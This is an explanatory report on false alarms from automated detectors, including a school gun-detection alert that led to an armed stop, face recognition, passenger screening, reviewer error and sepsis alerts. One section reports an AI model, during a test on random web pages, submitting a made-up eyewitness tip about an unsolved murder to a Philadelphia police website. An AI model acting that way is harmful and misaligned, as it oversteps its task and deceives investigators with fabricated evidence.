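Omnilert's spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the image still looked like a gun to most people even when they knew it wasn't one. He blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it. The police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated after several complaints, attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the bag, The Baltimore Banner reported. Omnilert's staff reviewed an image and passed it on within seconds. The county's reviewers then recognised the crisps. They had also received a short video and the camera's location, which may explain why they caught the error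 that Omnilert's staff had missed.

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. The district says principals and other administrators get these alerts only "for awareness purposes", but a principal who reads that someone at her school may have a gun will want to act.

The software sent a cancellation notice almost at once, through the right channel, to everyone who had received the alert, whereas the agency in Hawaii was slow to send out the correction to its missile warning. But the principal at Kenwood, the one recipient who was about to act, told the inspector general's investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. She said she had opened the link in the text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on the student's hand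 on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation text.

In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says that the principal overrode the cancellation and asks whether she had the authority to do so. The district maintains that she didn't know the alert had been cancelled, which would put the fault mainly in how the notice reached her. If the lawyer is right, the county also lacked an effective rule about who could reopen a cancelled alert.

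According to the students, she sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert. A screenshot doesn't change when the alert is cancelled. The officer called the precinct because it was after school hours. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, adds that the principal's message said the object "might not" be a weapon. If this second-hand account is accurate, her doubt got lost within six minutes, because the first officer to arrive was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

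Ten people in the police department had received the alert, and a police sergeant had helped cancel it, but the precinct still sent officers. At least six police cars came. The students allege that the officers had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. The officers found no gun. According to the lawsuit, they ordered the boys to their knees, then handcuffed and searched all four, while CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that they detained four and searched one.

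The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that the lawsuit quotes one officer as telling the students, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." A frightened teenager's reaction can make an armed stop far worse than anyone intended. No shots were fired, but Allen was in therapy a month later and avoided the benches where the police had found him.

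### How often the gun alerts were wrong

The inspector general reported that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. The software monitored 9,500 cameras according to the inspector general, or "over 7,000" according to the district. The students' lawyer says there are 12 false positives a day across the county.

If he is right, each camera produced a false alert about once every two years. If the software examined only one frame a second from each of the 9,500 cameras, it would examine about 820 million frames a day, and 12 false alerts a day would be one for every 68 million frames. Few detectors have a false-positive rate that low. The great majority of alerts still need no police response, because guns in schools are so rare.

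The New Republic reports the inspector general's result as 99% "false positives", which is a stronger claim than The Baltimore Banner's figure. The software can correctly detect a gun when no police response is needed, such as when a school's own police officer carries a pistol past a camera. An authorised test set off alerts at the Illinois security centre in a similar way. The PPV is below 1% if only alerts that need a police response count as correct, but it could be higher if every alert for a real gun counts.

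Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product, and its director of school safety told The Baltimore Banner that it had produced no false positives. But he also described contacting parents after the software flagged children playing with toy weapons. He evidently didn't count those alerts as false positives, so his figure can't be compared with Baltimore County's 99%. The more useful difference between the counties is that Charles County sends alerts only to its security team; the director said that "principals are not security experts."

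The alert at Kenwood carried a confidence rating of 90%, according to the lawsuit. That could have been the probability that the school needed the police only if such ratings were very rare. If nine in ten alerts with that rating needed the police, and fewer than one in 100 of all alerts did, then at most about one alert in 90 could have had a rating that high.

By 7:06 reviewers had also cancelled the alert, which was much better evidence than the rating. Suppose that 1% of alerts need the police, and that reviewers mistakenly cancel 5% of those and correctly cancel 99% of the others. The probability that a cancelled alert needs the police is then about 1 in 2,000. These review rates are invented, but any competent review would push the probability well below the original 1%. The police sent at least six cars even though the cancellation had made the alert less credible.

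An alert is more likely to lead to an armed police response when it goes to more people. Suppose that 5,000 alerts each went to 12 people who had no part in the review. One recipient who misjudges one of those 60,000 messages can bring armed officers to a school. Even if recipients acted correctly on 99.99% of the messages, about six would still lead to a mistaken call.

### Did the system work as designed?

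After the incident, Omnilert said "the system operated as designed", and the superintendent of schools said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. They meant that the software had detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review. When the students sued a year later, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that the system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome".

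This is a reasonable defence of the detector, because a reviewer can dismiss a picture of a bag of crisps in seconds. But even with a low threshold and many false alerts, the detector can still miss a real gun. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot another student dead and then killed himself, and an injured student is now suing Omnilert because its software there didn't detect the handgun. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports that, according to the lawsuit, a spokesperson for the Nashville schools said the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read".

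The claim is much weaker for the whole chain. The superintendent explained that a person had to verify a credible threat before the police could respond. On 20 October the reviewers rejected the threat and the police responded anyway, so the system failed by her own description. Omnilert avoided this difficulty by saying that its involvement had "concluded" once someone had marked the event as resolved in its software.

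The district's staff may not have known what the design required. A spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by contacting the school's police officer, but by Thursday of that week said that administrators should deal directly with the central security office. The district told the inspector general that it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it produced no attendance records, so investigators couldn't verify this. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. UA.News reports that the principal had received no training on Omnilert.

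Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but nothing in the chain enforced that. The inspector general found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police become involved, WMAR-2 News reports. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train staff and police twice a year. The district agreed. The students' lawyers go further in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, proposing that the dispatch system record cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone.

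Training and a better app make people less likely to miss a cancellation. Removing principals from the list of recipients, or having the dispatcher check the alert's status, could have prevented the armed stop even though this principal missed the cancellation.

The inspector general also rejected the claim that the software was racially biased. All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. According to The Baltimore Banner, the finding was based on the software analyzing objects without considering a person's race or gender. This is weak evidence, because a detector can make more errors on one group without using race as an input. A test for bias would compare the number of false alerts for each group with how often that group appears on camera. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the boys had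 been white, which no test of the software could answer.

### Number plates: a wrong reading or a wrong record

The gun detector at Kenwood only had to identify an object in a picture. A licence-plate reader photographs a passing car, turns the plate into text and checks that text against a list of plates the police want to find. It can misread the plate, or read it correctly but match it to an inaccurate record.

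A misread plate or an incomplete police record can lead to a stop at gunpoint. In the Upchurch case of 2024, the plate reader misread a character, and in the Feder case of 2026, the police record of a stolen plate was incomplete. An incomplete record can match too many cars. Two American states can issue the same combination of letters and digits, so a record that leaves out the state would match an innocent driver's plate as well as the stolen one.

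An invented example shows why it matters which error is more common. Suppose a city's cameras read 1,000,000 plates in a day and misread 1% of them, and one misreading in a thousand produces a plate that is on the list. Of the cars that pass, 100 really are stolen and listed. Another 100 match the list only because of a bad record, such as an entry for a stolen car that the owner has since got back.

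| | Correct alerts | False alerts from misreadings | False alerts from bad records | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 99 | 10 | 99 | 47.6% |
| Cameras misread half as many plates | 99.5 | 5 | 99.5 | 48.8% |
| No bad records | 99 | 10 | 0 | 90.8% |

In this city, an error-free list nearly doubles the share of alerts that are correct, while better cameras barely change it. A vendor's accuracy test would not show this because it measures only how well the cameras read plates, not whether the records are right.

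The two errors also need different checks. An officer can catch a misreading in seconds by comparing the photograph with the text of the alert, or by reading the plate of the car ahead. The same comparison makes a bad record more convincing, because the plate does match. The officer has to ask the agency that entered the record whether it is current and complete, and whether it describes this car.

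Bad records also last longer than misreadings. A misreading caused by dirt or glare at one camera may not recur at the next. A bad record can trigger an alert at every camera that uses the list, as the single Rite Aid watchlist entry did in store after store. If the police let the driver go but don't correct the record, another patrol can stop the same driver the next day. The Kenwood screenshot was a similar bad record, because it preserved an alert that the reviewers had already withdrawn.

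### Face recognition: from a candidate to an arrest

The police use face recognition in two ways. The London cameras looked for people on a watchlist. In an investigation, the police more often start with a picture of an unknown offender and search a large database for similar faces. The software returns the people who look most like the offender, called candidates, as suggestions about whom to investigate.

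Angela Lipps spent five months in jail after a candidate match became an arrest, and she left jail only in December 2025.

A face recognition search can identify the wrong person even when the software compares faces very well, because the offender may not be in the database. Suppose the police run 1,000 searches. In 400 of them, the database contains the offender, and the software ranks that person first 95% of the time. In the other 600, every candidate is innocent. If the software always returns its best match, only 380 of the 1,000 top candidates (38%) are the offender. Now suppose a minimum score removes 80% of the results from searches where the offender is missing, and none of the others. The police then have 380 correct candidates and 140 wrong ones, for a PPV of 73%. That is good enough to justify further investigation, but if the police arrested every candidate, more than one in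 four arrests would be wrongful.

How much the PPV rises depends on what the police check next. A detective who compares the two photographs might confirm 95% of the correct candidates but also 80% of the wrong ones, because the software has already picked the innocent people who look most like the offender. The PPV would then rise only from 73% to 76%. If the detective instead checks where the candidate was at the time of the crime, and this clears 95% of the innocent candidates but only 5% of the guilty ones, the PPV rises to 98%. These figures are also invented, but they show why a witness or detective who agrees that the faces look alike adds little to a match based on the same likeness.

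The content of the database also matters, but in a different way from a list of stolen plates. Even a genuine, correctly named photograph exposes the person in it to a mistaken match in every search. Fortune (2023) reports that supporters defend the technology by saying that most of the images searched are criminal mugshots rather than driving-licence photos or random pictures. Searching mostly mugshots limits the number of people at risk, but it concentrates the risk on people the police have arrested before, some of whom were innocent then too. Critics add that the software misidentifies people of colour more often than white people. Supporters reply that it has helped to solve killings and find missing people.

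A mistaken arrest is also harder to correct than a mistaken stop. At Kenwood, police searched Allen's pockets and bag and found no gun. A person accused of a crime that someone else committed weeks earlier has no such quick way to prove their innocence. They may have to show where they were on a particular day, and it is hard to collect receipts and find witnesses from jail. In one of several earlier lawsuits over such arrests, covered by Fortune, the plaintiff sued a sheriff and a detective, whereas the Kenwood students have also sued the company that made the detector.

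### The false tip in Philadelphia

AI systems can also send the police false information without detecting anything. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" at the time, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). The model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms.

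The Philadelphia report was fabricated, not a false positive. There was no scene or witness, and nobody had asked the model to look for suspects, whereas the software at Kenwood misclassified a real scene. Sensitivity and false-positive rates therefore don't measure this kind of error. A better detector wouldn't have prevented it, but a ban on submitting forms might have.

The tip had no consequences for anyone. The police website marked it as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Police officials didn't explain why. FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that, according to officials, a person reviews every tip before the police investigate it. The spam filter stopped this one first, so the incident doesn't show how a reviewer would have judged it. Such filters exist to catch messages like this one, which was vague and came from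 a stranger. At Kenwood, by contrast, the warning came from a principal and then from a police officer, and people rarely treat a colleague's message as possible spam.

A spam filter is also a detector, and its false positives are tips from honest witnesses that the police never see. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, more than two months after the model had sent the tip. The department hadn't known about the tip until then, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". It found the message in the site's records only because it knew what to look for, and a real witness's tip could sit among the spam for just as long.

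## Does human review catch the false alarms?

Organisations that act on alerts often answer worries about false positives by saying that a person checks every alert first. This can be a strong safeguard. At Kenwood, the county's reviewers recognised the false alarm within two minutes, and the armed stop happened only because others acted without regard to their decision. But reviewers also approve false alerts and dismiss true ones. How often they make these errors depends on their workload, what machine output they have already seen and how rare true cases are in their queue.

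### The reviewer's own error rates

How much a reviewer helps depends on what share of true alerts and what share of false alerts the reviewer confirms. Suppose the company in the running example freezes only the accounts that a clerk confirms.

| Clerk | Bad accounts confirmed | Good accounts confirmed | Bad accounts frozen | Good accounts frozen | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
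| Careful | 90% | 5% | 810 | about 500 | 62% |
| Credulous | 90% | 50% | 810 | 4,995 | 14% |
| Dismissive | 20% | 1% | 180 | about 100 | 64% |

The careful and credulous clerks stop the same 810 bad accounts, but the credulous clerk freezes ten times as many good ones. Confirmation by the careful clerk multiplies the odds that an account is bad by 18, compared with 1.8 for the credulous clerk.

The dismissive clerk has the highest PPV in the table but releases 720 of the 900 flagged bad accounts. A company that judges its clerks by complaints from wrongly frozen customers would rate this clerk the best of the three. To tell a careful clerk from a dismissive one, the company also has to know how many bad accounts each releases.

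Careful review takes a lot of time when most alerts are false. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each takes about 900 hours, and only 75 of those hours go to bad accounts. The careful clerk spends an average of about 67 minutes on review for every bad account the company freezes.

If the company pays for only 400 hours, the clerk can give 4,800 alerts the full five minutes and leave the rest to the default action. If the alerts are in random order, those reviews lead to about 360 frozen bad accounts and 220 frozen good ones. The clerk can instead look at every alert for just over two minutes, and only this option lets the company say that a person reviews every alert. If the hurried clerk confirms 80% of the bad accounts and 20% of the good ones, the company freezes 720 bad accounts and about 2,000 good ones, which is twice as many bad accounts and nine times as many good ones as under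 the first option.

### Warnings that people stop reading

When a hospital doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may warn of a wrong dose or a dangerous combination with another drug, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the published studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts.

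A high override rate doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. In the running example, a perfect reviewer would dismiss 92% of the alerts because 92% of them are false. The careful clerk dismisses 88% and the dismissive one 97%, and a manager who saw only those percentages might not notice much difference.

According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from an American patient-safety service, most drug-order warnings are clinically unimportant and doctors are right to ignore them. More worryingly, doctors also override most of the "critical" ones, which warn of severe harm. In one case the guide describes, a teenager in hospital received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the doctor who ordered it to "just ignore the alerts".

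The volume of alerts explains much of this. PSNet cites a study of primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day. Spending five minutes on each would take more than eight hours, leaving no time for patients. Even a conscientious doctor therefore has to decide which alerts to skip before knowing what they contain.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them of recommended care. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same consultation. It also fell when more of the reminders were repeats. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline steadily over time, which suggests that clinicians accepted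 fewer reminders because they were overloaded or had seen the same message before, rather than because they gradually became numb to all reminders. The study was observational, and clinicians may have been right to ignore some of the reminders.

Fewer studies measure how a reviewer's judgment changes during a shift. Ndichu and colleagues propose that security centres measure how far an analyst's accuracy falls between the start of a shift and some hours later, and what share of alerts get no decision. The evidence they cite for such a decline is mainly analysts' own accounts. They also report that overloaded analysts write blanket rules to suppress alerts, or skim the queue and trust the tool's severity score. A single overloaded team can therefore dismiss some alerts unread and accept the tool's score for others.

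### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for contrary evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it on 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and rated how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

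| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Great | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The least experienced were especially likely to follow a wrong suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, which is the error a reviewer of false alarms is supposed to catch. This was an experiment rather than clinical work, and a wrong rating doesn't always lead to a wrong decision about the patient. But the radiologists were trained specialists with the full image in front of them, and most bank clerks reviewing a flagged account have neither the training nor such direct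 evidence.

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the detector's output. This is harder with alerts than with mammograms, because an account reaches the clerk only if the detector flagged it, so the clerk already knows the result. The company could hide the result by mixing some unflagged accounts into the queue, though this would give the clerk more accounts to review. If the company already knew that those accounts were good, it could also use them to measure how often the clerk mistakes a good account for a bad one.

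A second reviewer can be swayed by the first reviewer's decision. Suppose the careful clerk's roughly 1,310 confirmed accounts go to a colleague with the same error rates. If the colleague sees the evidence but not the clerk's decision, and makes independent errors, the company freezes 729 bad accounts and about 25 good ones, for a PPV of 97%. This second check takes only about 110 hours. If the colleague instead sees the clerk's signature and confirms 99% of the bad accounts and 90% of the good ones, the company freezes about 800 bad accounts and 450 good ones, for a PPV of 64%, compared with 62% for the careful clerk alone.

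### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they look carefully. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, in a task that imitated luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

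Volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake, so in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) repeated the test with professionals. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six radiologists later read just those 100 cases, half of them with cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

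This prevalence effect can arise partly because reviewers who rarely see a true case become readier to clear people, both innocent and guilty. That is welcome if the action is severe and the missed cases are minor, but the company should know it is happening. If it tests its clerks on a training set in which half the accounts are bad, it will probably overestimate the share of bad accounts they catch in the real queue, where one in twelve is bad.

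If rarity has the same effect on how well people notice errors, a very accurate detector creates the opposite problem, because its false alarms are rare enough for reviewers to miss. An officer in London who compares the faces after each face-recognition alert sees a false match only about once in 200 comparisons. Neither experiment tested people looking for a machine's rare mistakes, but an officer who has just seen 200 correct matches has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

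### Why some reviewers dismiss and others approve

Reviewers tend to drift towards the answer that is usually right. If 92% of alerts are false, a clerk can dismiss them all unread and be right 92% of the time. An officer in London, where 99.5% are correct, could approve them all unread and be wrong about only one in 200. Both habits save effort and score well on a simple count of correct decisions, but they make the review worthless because the decision no longer depends on the evidence.

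The two habits also need opposite corrections. A warning to take alerts more seriously helps a clerk who dismisses too many, but leads a clerk who trusts them too readily to freeze even more good accounts. A warning about false alarms does the reverse. A manager who doesn't know which habit the clerks have can easily make the clerks' errors worse.

Reviewers respond to the risk of blame as well as to accuracy. A clerk who releases an account that turns out to be fraudulent has their name on the decision, but if they freeze an honest customer's account, the complaint goes to a call centre and may never reach them. Approving the alert is therefore safer for the clerk even when it is probably wrong. In hospitals, fear of blame affects the people who develop the software. According to a 2016 commentary cited by PSNet, developers have been reluctant to remove alerts because they feared being held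 liable if a patient came to harm without a warning. As a result, doctors have more alerts to dismiss.

Reviewers' decisions also depend on which option the system makes easier. A doctor who gets a drug warning has already decided to prescribe the drug and only has to dismiss the warning to continue. A clerk whose software has already frozen an account has to act to unfreeze it, so leaving the freeze in place is easier. With the same evidence, the same clerk might decline to freeze an account when the prompt is "Freeze?" but leave it frozen when the prompt is "Release?". Time pressure strengthens this effect, because someone with thirty seconds per alert will mostly take whichever option needs no explanation.

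A clerk who sees only a score can only agree with it or guess, however fair-minded and unhurried the clerk is. Reviewers who have their own evidence, such as a payslip that explains an unusual deposit, can overrule the system whether it flagged the case or cleared it. The information on the screen therefore probably matters more than how often managers remind reviewers to be vigilant.

Reducing the number of alerts especially helps to keep reviewers from dismissing them. PSNet holds up the aviation industry as an example because it designs cockpits to give pilots only highly consequential alerts. The guide recommends similar measures for hospitals: remove unimportant warnings, use the patient's own test results to decide whether a warning applies, and interrupt the doctor only for severe ones. A similar programme at Veterans Affairs, which also trained doctors to manage their alerts, achieved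 what the guide calls a "small but meaningful" reduction in alerts. Fewer false alerts would also give reviewers more time for each alert, but if the detector became good enough, reviewers would have to guard against approving everything.

### Air passengers: review on a large scale

The European Union relies on human review when it screens nearly everyone who flies into or out of it. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send the data from each booking, called the passenger name record or PNR, to a unit in each member state. The unit's software compares every passenger with databases of wanted people and objects. It can also look for preset patterns, such as a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay. The unit's officials check each match before passing it on to the police or other authorities.

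According to the European Commission (2020), the software flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and the units passed on 0.11% after this second stage. For every million passengers, officials rejected about 4,800 of 5,900 alerts, or 81%. In 2018, the software flagged 0.25% and the units passed on 0.04%, so officials rejected 84%.

The Court of Justice of the European Union had these figures when it ruled on the directive in 2022, in a case brought by the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group. It said "at least five out of six" matches were wrong, which is slightly too high for 2019. The court acknowledged that so many false positives limited the system's suitability for fighting terrorism and serious crime. But it upheld the directive, on a narrow reading, because the screening had already identified some passengers who presented a risk and because people check the matches.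 It said the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification".

The court also said that officials need objective criteria for judging a match and must hold it back if their review leaves no grounds for reasonable suspicion. If the official and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the official's result. Under these rules, officials drop a doubtful match by default, whereas a bank's freeze is automatic. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) repeats the reasonable-suspicion standard and says units should also apply it before screening begins, so that the facts behind a search could themselves meet it.

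The judgment also rules out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention or review. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that if nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the individual review could become redundant.

A person can check many of the current matches well. *Passenger data at German police* (2021), a report on the German unit's figures, explains that the software often matches passengers whose names resemble those of wanted people, and that the booking data often contain no date of birth. An official who finds the date of birth elsewhere can settle whether the passenger is the wanted person. A match with a suspicious travel pattern, such as a long and expensive route, is harder to check because the passenger really did travel that way, and the official has to judge whether there was an innocent reason.

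German figures show how much the rejection rate for database matches can vary within one country. The 2019 figures come from *Passenger data at German police* and the 2022 figures from a Bundestag document. The latest figures come from another Bundestag document and appear to be for 2024, judging by heise's *BKA*, a news report on the same 548 million passenger records.

| Year | Database matches | Left or passed on after review | Rejected |
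|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 111,588 | 1,960 | 98% |
| 2022 | 441,608 | 87,845 | 80% |
| 2024 | 207,409 | about 90,000 | 57% |

A falling rejection rate could mean that the software improved or that the officials became less strict. Between 2022 and 2024, the unit received more passenger records, but the number of matches fell by half and the number passed on hardly changed. This looks more like the software improved and stopped producing many of the matches that officials used to reject. The figures can't prove this, and the much lower number for 2019 may reflect a different way of counting.

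The German officials also seem to have more time than the clerk in the running example. The federal budget funded about 217 posts connected with the screening. If everyone in those posts only reviewed database matches, each would have had about 950 a year, or roughly four per working day. Many of them also do other work, so the reviewers' load must be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to leave them only five minutes per match.

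Even a match that survives review seldom leads to an arrest. Of the roughly 90,000 matches passed on in 2024, 67,059 concerned objects rather than people, and heise reports that nobody had evaluated what came of them. The searches for people led to 10,426 measures, including 1,525 arrests. Most of the others were searches, observation or attempts to find out where someone lived. Police made about one arrest for every 136 database matches. The other 135 weren't necessarily false, because many alerts are only for observing someone or reporting where they are.

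The Bundestag document on the 2022 figures uses "true positives" to mean the matches that officials passed on. This assumes the reviewers were right, although a reviewer can confirm a false match or reject a real one. Wernick and colleagues similarly argue that the court relied on human verification without dealing with the base-rate problem, and they call the resulting safeguards a "legal fiction". Their criticism about base rates seems too harsh, since the court knew that most matches were wrong and gave that as its reason for requiring review. Their stronger point is that there is no public information about how accurate the review is.

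Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults about a hypothetical automated check of 200 passengers. In the scenario, police officers examined the personal data of everyone flagged and sorted the real threats from the false alarms. For air travel, respondents accepted an average of about 26 false alarms per 200 passengers, or 13%, far more than the 0.59% of passengers whom the real systems flagged in 2019. The number of real criminals in the scenario, which ranged from none to four, made no measurable difference to their answers. But the scenario assumed that the officers never mistook an innocent passenger for a threat, so the survey doesn't show how many false alarms people would accept if officers failed to catch some of them.

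The Commission's figures are compatible with very different numbers of such mistakes. In 2019, there were 5,900 alerts and 1,100 confirmed matches per million passengers. If officials confirmed 90% of the true matches and 5% of the false ones, about 850 of the 1,100 confirmed matches were true, a PPV of 77%. If they instead confirmed 15% of the false ones, only about 260 were true, a PPV of 23%. Officials rejected 81% of the alerts in both cases. The directive doesn't require member states to report false positives or false negatives, so the public can't tell which case is closer to reality.

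## What do false sepsis alerts do in hospitals?

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). *Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that one in five American adults with sepsis die or enter hospice care. Early signs such as fever and confusion also occur in many other illnesses, so hospitals use software to search patients' records for signs that staff may have missed.

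A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert has to weigh the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have sepsis against the harm of delaying treatment for one who does. By contrast, an official who doubts a match between an air passenger and a wanted person can withhold it without putting the passenger at risk.

### From a score to antibiotics

The Epic Sepsis Model is probably the most widely used software of this kind. It is made by Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for electronic patient records. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient from data such as vital signs, test results, diagnoses and medicines. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

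Hospitals respond to sepsis alerts in different ways. Infection Control Today (2026) describes the process that Goshen Health, an American health system, settled on after some trial and error. A unit secretary, who is always at a workstation, sees the alert and takes it to a doctor or another clinician. If the clinician also suspects sepsis, staff write the time of the alert on a paper tracking sheet and pass the case to a nurse, who starts a standard set of urgent steps called a bundle. Sepsis bundles typically include a blood test for lactate (which rises when tissues are short of oxygen), blood cultures to look for bacteria, antibiotics and, for some patients, intravenous fluids.

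The case for treating sepsis quickly rests on studies, cited by Dutta and colleagues, that link each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. If that is a relative increase, a patient with a 20% risk of dying would have a risk of about 25% after a six-hour delay. But the link doesn't prove that the delay caused the deaths, and the evidence for the standard bundle of sepsis treatments is mixed. Becker's Hospital Review's *Another study questions SEP-1 bundle* reports two studies that found little or no association between following the US government's sepsis rule (SEP-1) and lower mortality. American hospitals can lose federal funding if they don't follow the rule, which gives them a reason to treat doubtful cases.

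If a clinician checks a false alert and dismisses it, the ward loses a few minutes and the patient is unharmed. If the clinician is unsure and starts treatment, the patient gets needles, antibiotics and possibly fluids, which can strain a weak heart. Antibiotics kill harmless gut bacteria, which allows *Clostridioides difficile*, a cause of severe diarrhoea, to take over. They also encourage resistant bacteria, which endanger other patients on the ward. False alerts also add to alert fatigue. In the trial behind *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention*, an alert fired over 30,000 times, but staff opened the short lesson attached to it only 30 times.

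### How often the alerts are right

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best figures on the current version of Epic's model. The study followed 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of these stays and visits. For each system, the researchers picked the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of the stays with sepsis before the sepsis began. At the same sensitivity, the first version of the model did worse, with a positive predictive value (the share of flags that were correct) of 7% to 14%.

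| Health system | Stays with sepsis | False-positive rate | PPV per stay | PPV per score, next four hours | High scores to evaluate per true case, next four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 2% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 2% | 60 |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 4% | 24 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 2% | 43 |

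In the "per stay" column, an alert counts as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. Even by this generous standard, at least three-quarters of flagged patients never developed sepsis. MetroHealth's false-positive rate was a third of OHSU's, but its PPV was lower because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. In every 1,000 stays at Michigan, the model would flag about 25 patients with sepsis and 163 without it.

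The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copies another's threshold may get very different results. The 60% figure also excludes some of the sickest patients. In the first hour, the model's scores are unreliable without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there to about 42%.

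The PPV also depends on how researchers define sepsis, because no single test can establish who has it. Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and scored it against three standard definitions. With thresholds chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, the PPV was 11.4% under the definition used to train the model, but 6.8% and 5.9% under the other two. All the definitions are imperfect. Some count a patient as septic only after a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a false alert that prompts a doctor to order them can be counted as true.

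A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem at Mass General Brigham, where the PPV never rose above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. At any threshold, a hospital that treated patients on the score alone would therefore treat more people without sepsis than with it. Dutta and colleagues warn of overtreatment for this reason.

Even so, the alerts can give doctors new information. Wong and colleagues measured how long the alerts came before a doctor's first sign of suspicion, such as an order for antibiotics or a lactate test. Among the patients the model correctly flagged, the median lead was 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system. That is enough time to start treatment earlier, if staff can distinguish these patients from the others with alerts.

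### Right about the patient but not about the time

In the last two columns of the table, each high score counts separately and is correct only if sepsis begins within the next four hours. By that standard, the PPV falls to between 2% and 4%, and staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one true case.

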